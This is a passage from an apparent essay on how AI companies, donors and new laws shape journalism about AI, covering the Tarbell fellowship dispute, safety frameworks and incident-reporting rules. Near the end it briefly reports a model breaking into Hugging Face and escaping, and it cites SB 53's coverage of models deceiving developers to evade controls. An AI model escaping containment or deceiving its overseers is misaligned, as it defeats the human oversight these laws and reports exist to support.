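The plan has a commercial weakness. A rival that publishes a "best model yet" story at 12:01 p.m. will get many of the readers, and a company that dislikes the desk's terms can invite another outlet next time. But a desk that can test the model itself on Monday afternoon loses less if it isn't invited. In the simple model of softening, halving the monthly value of access was enough to make a critical story worth publishing.

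### The Tarbell dispute

Few newsrooms can afford three extra people, and donors have offered to pay for some of them. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, launched in 2022, pays early-career reporters to spend several months covering AI at newsrooms such as Bloomberg, *Time* and NBC News. Its fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

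The fellow at NBC wrote about OpenAI's treatment of its critics. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company had received subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, as part of its court fight with Elon Musk. The nonprofits said the subpoenas were far too broad and looked like intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had played them down as routine fact-finding, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025).

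This story prompted OpenAI's private complaint to NBC. Tani writes that the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. Tarbell's donors include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI and was mentioned in the story. The institute had given Tarbell between $100,000 and $1 million. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates the gift to 2024. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article.

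Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates the centre's funding from what its fellows write, and that Tarbell never directs assignments or angles. Crosson accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media said the newsrooms' own editors supervise the fellows, though none would discuss it on the record. OpenAI declined to comment.

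Tani, who covers media for Semafor, thought the Tarbell fellows had produced real scoops, including some that were positive about AI and some that criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic. He still suggested that editors think twice before hosting journalists paid by an outside group with an ideological view of the subject. Semafor had itself hosted a fellow, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani also asked an expert on the ethics of nonprofit media to comment, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined.

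OpenAI was right that readers should have known about the money. NBC could have disclosed it in one sentence on the first day, and not doing so gave the company an easy complaint. But the funding doesn't make the story wrong. Subpoenas are documents, and OpenAI didn't deny sending them. The accusation was also already public. Five days before NBC's article, Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin, the lawyer for a small group called Encode, had accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine a state AI bill.

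A firewall around individual stories still leaves donors a lot of influence over which subjects get reporters. The Washington Examiner notes that NBC announced big layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. NBC may well have wanted an AI reporter anyway, but it didn't have to pay this one's salary. Tarbell also gives grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for single projects. *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2026) lists six areas in which it sought work in June 2026. The first was accountability reporting on frontier AI companies, and the others were explainers, policy, labour, the military and China. A reporter who wanted to investigate how a nonprofit lobbies for AI safety laws could probably have applied under policy, but might have doubted they would get a grant.

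The *Examiner* reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. This is weak evidence of donor influence, because the review didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat. The subjects it treated as suspicious include deepfakes, cheating and data centres' energy use, which reporters covering AI routinely write about. A fairer test would compare a fellow's stories with those of staff reporters in the same newsroom.

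### Whether donors replace companies

The Pulitzer Center, an older nonprofit that funds reporting on many subjects, runs the AI Accountability Network. The network mostly supports individual investigations by freelancers and by journalists who stay at their own outlets, so newsrooms don't come to rely on it for salaries. Because AI is only one of the Center's subjects, a donor with strong views about AI has less influence over the organisation. The Center itself worries about money from the industry. Pulitzer Center's *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026) recalls that publishers came to depend on Google's and Facebook's tools for reaching readers, and argues that AI companies are now making a similar offer.

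OpenAI, which complained about who paid NBC's reporter, also funds journalism. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid for Axios to expand its local coverage to cities including Pittsburgh and Kansas City, and the story includes a disclosure that the two companies have a deal. In September 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced programmes with two American journalism schools. The cases differ because a reporter covering Pittsburgh's city council rarely has reason to write about OpenAI, while a Tarbell fellow covers AI full time. The journalism students may be a closer comparison, since some of them will go on to cover technology.

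Data-reporting newsrooms face similar questions. Angwin later founded Proof News, which lists DuckDuckGo, a search company, among its supporters on its *Donors* page and promises a firewall between revenue and coverage. If Proof News tested Google's AI answers and found problems with them, readers would still need to know that one of Google's competitors had helped fund the newsroom.

Donors have less leverage over a reporter than a company does in some ways. The Future of Life Institute can't deny a reporter OpenAI's test results, because it doesn't have them. A reporter on a fellowship also moves on after some months, whereas a staff reporter may need the same press office for ten years. But a fellow who wants a second fellowship, or a career among people who worry about AI, has some reason to please donors, much as Xu's reporters may have hoped for jobs in industry.

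The donors' interests are also mixed. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Tarbell's largest donor and wants AI companies to take risks seriously, but Tani describes it as having ties to Anthropic. It is also the main funder of Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, whose *Editorial standards and ethics* promises independence from funders. A reader who suspects bias against AI companies in general might also check whether Anthropic is treated more leniently than OpenAI, though nobody seems to have measured this.

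Donor money therefore doesn't free a newsroom from its dependence on access. NBC still wants interviews with Altman, whoever pays the fellow. The money adds a dependence on donors, which often biases coverage in the opposite direction, but the two biases don't cancel out within any one article. Disclosure at the top of each affected story would help, and so would several donors who disagree with one another. A newsroom that pays its own technical editor would at least have someone with no stake in the next grant.

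### Records that nobody has to offer

Investigative reporters tend to care more about documents than about interviews. "For me, access means access to documents," Jason Leopold of Bloomberg says in CJR's *Access Isn’t Everything* (2026). When the *Boston Globe* investigated abuse in the Catholic Church in 2002, the cardinal of Boston didn't want to see its questions, and the newspaper relied on court records, lawyers and people who had been abused. Leopold also says that American public-records requests have become harder. Public-records laws cover an AI company only through its dealings with government.

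Lawsuits can make information about a private company public. In Musk's case against OpenAI, lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath, and the transcript was released in late 2025. It confirmed that he had written the board a 52-page memo criticising Altman, and that much of the material had come from one colleague, Mira Murati. Any reporter could read the transcript without OpenAI's help. The same lawsuit also produced the subpoenas that frightened the nonprofits, some of which were reporters' sources.

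Safety frameworks are another kind of record. They set out what dangers a company will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. In February 2026 *Fortune* reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had compared OpenAI's framework with its release of a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for hacking. The group said the framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it thought this one couldn't do.

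A reporter can follow that dispute using two public documents. The dispute also had legal weight, because California's SB 53, the law at issue in Calvin's accusation, had taken effect the month before. A company that breaks its own published framework can now face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

### What the new laws make public

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outsiders took part. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe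 what kind of information they removed and why.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with agreed amendments. It closely follows California's law but takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their makers a year later.

| Law | What the public sees | What only officials see | Deadline for reporting incidents |
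|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from models used inside the company | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Safety framework and related disclosures | Incident reports to a new state office | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | A summary of the data used in training | Technical documentation, serious incidents and, for companies that signed a voluntary code, detailed safety reports | Without undue delay, with set limits in the code |

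The public gets the documents a company writes about its plans, but the accounts of what went wrong, which are more useful to a reporter, go to an official. California exempts these incident reports from its public-records law. Its emergency-services office is to publish a yearly summary from 2027, but the office will combine the details and remove the names. Reporters might learn from a summary that developers reported four incidents, but they would have to find out for themselves which companies had them.

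Some of this secrecy is justified. A company that expects its incident report to appear in the newspaper may describe the incident as vaguely as it can, and a detailed account of an escape could help someone repeat it. But the state could publish the company's name, the date and a one-line description after 90 days without revealing much. That would be enough for a reporter to start making calls, as the Federal Trade Commission's complaint counts were for the reporters who investigated Ameriquest.

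California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers harm to people and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so whether the company had to report the break-in depends on how the model got out and how much the escape raised the risk. OpenAI would have been the first to judge both. The same is true of the limited internet access that led to its September pause. The public knows about both incidents because OpenAI announced them.

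Employees can fill some of the gap, and SB 53 protects a few of them, namely staff whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. It bans contracts that would stop these staff from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. The law may not cover an engineer who only overhears that someone skipped a test. Its protection applies to disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, so an employee who calls a newspaper can't rely on it. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

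European law goes further. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They protect workers who go public if they first reported the problem to authorities who didn't respond adequately in time, or if they have good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. A safety researcher in Paris might therefore be legally protected for calling a reporter, while SB 53 wouldn't protect a colleague in San Francisco who did the same.
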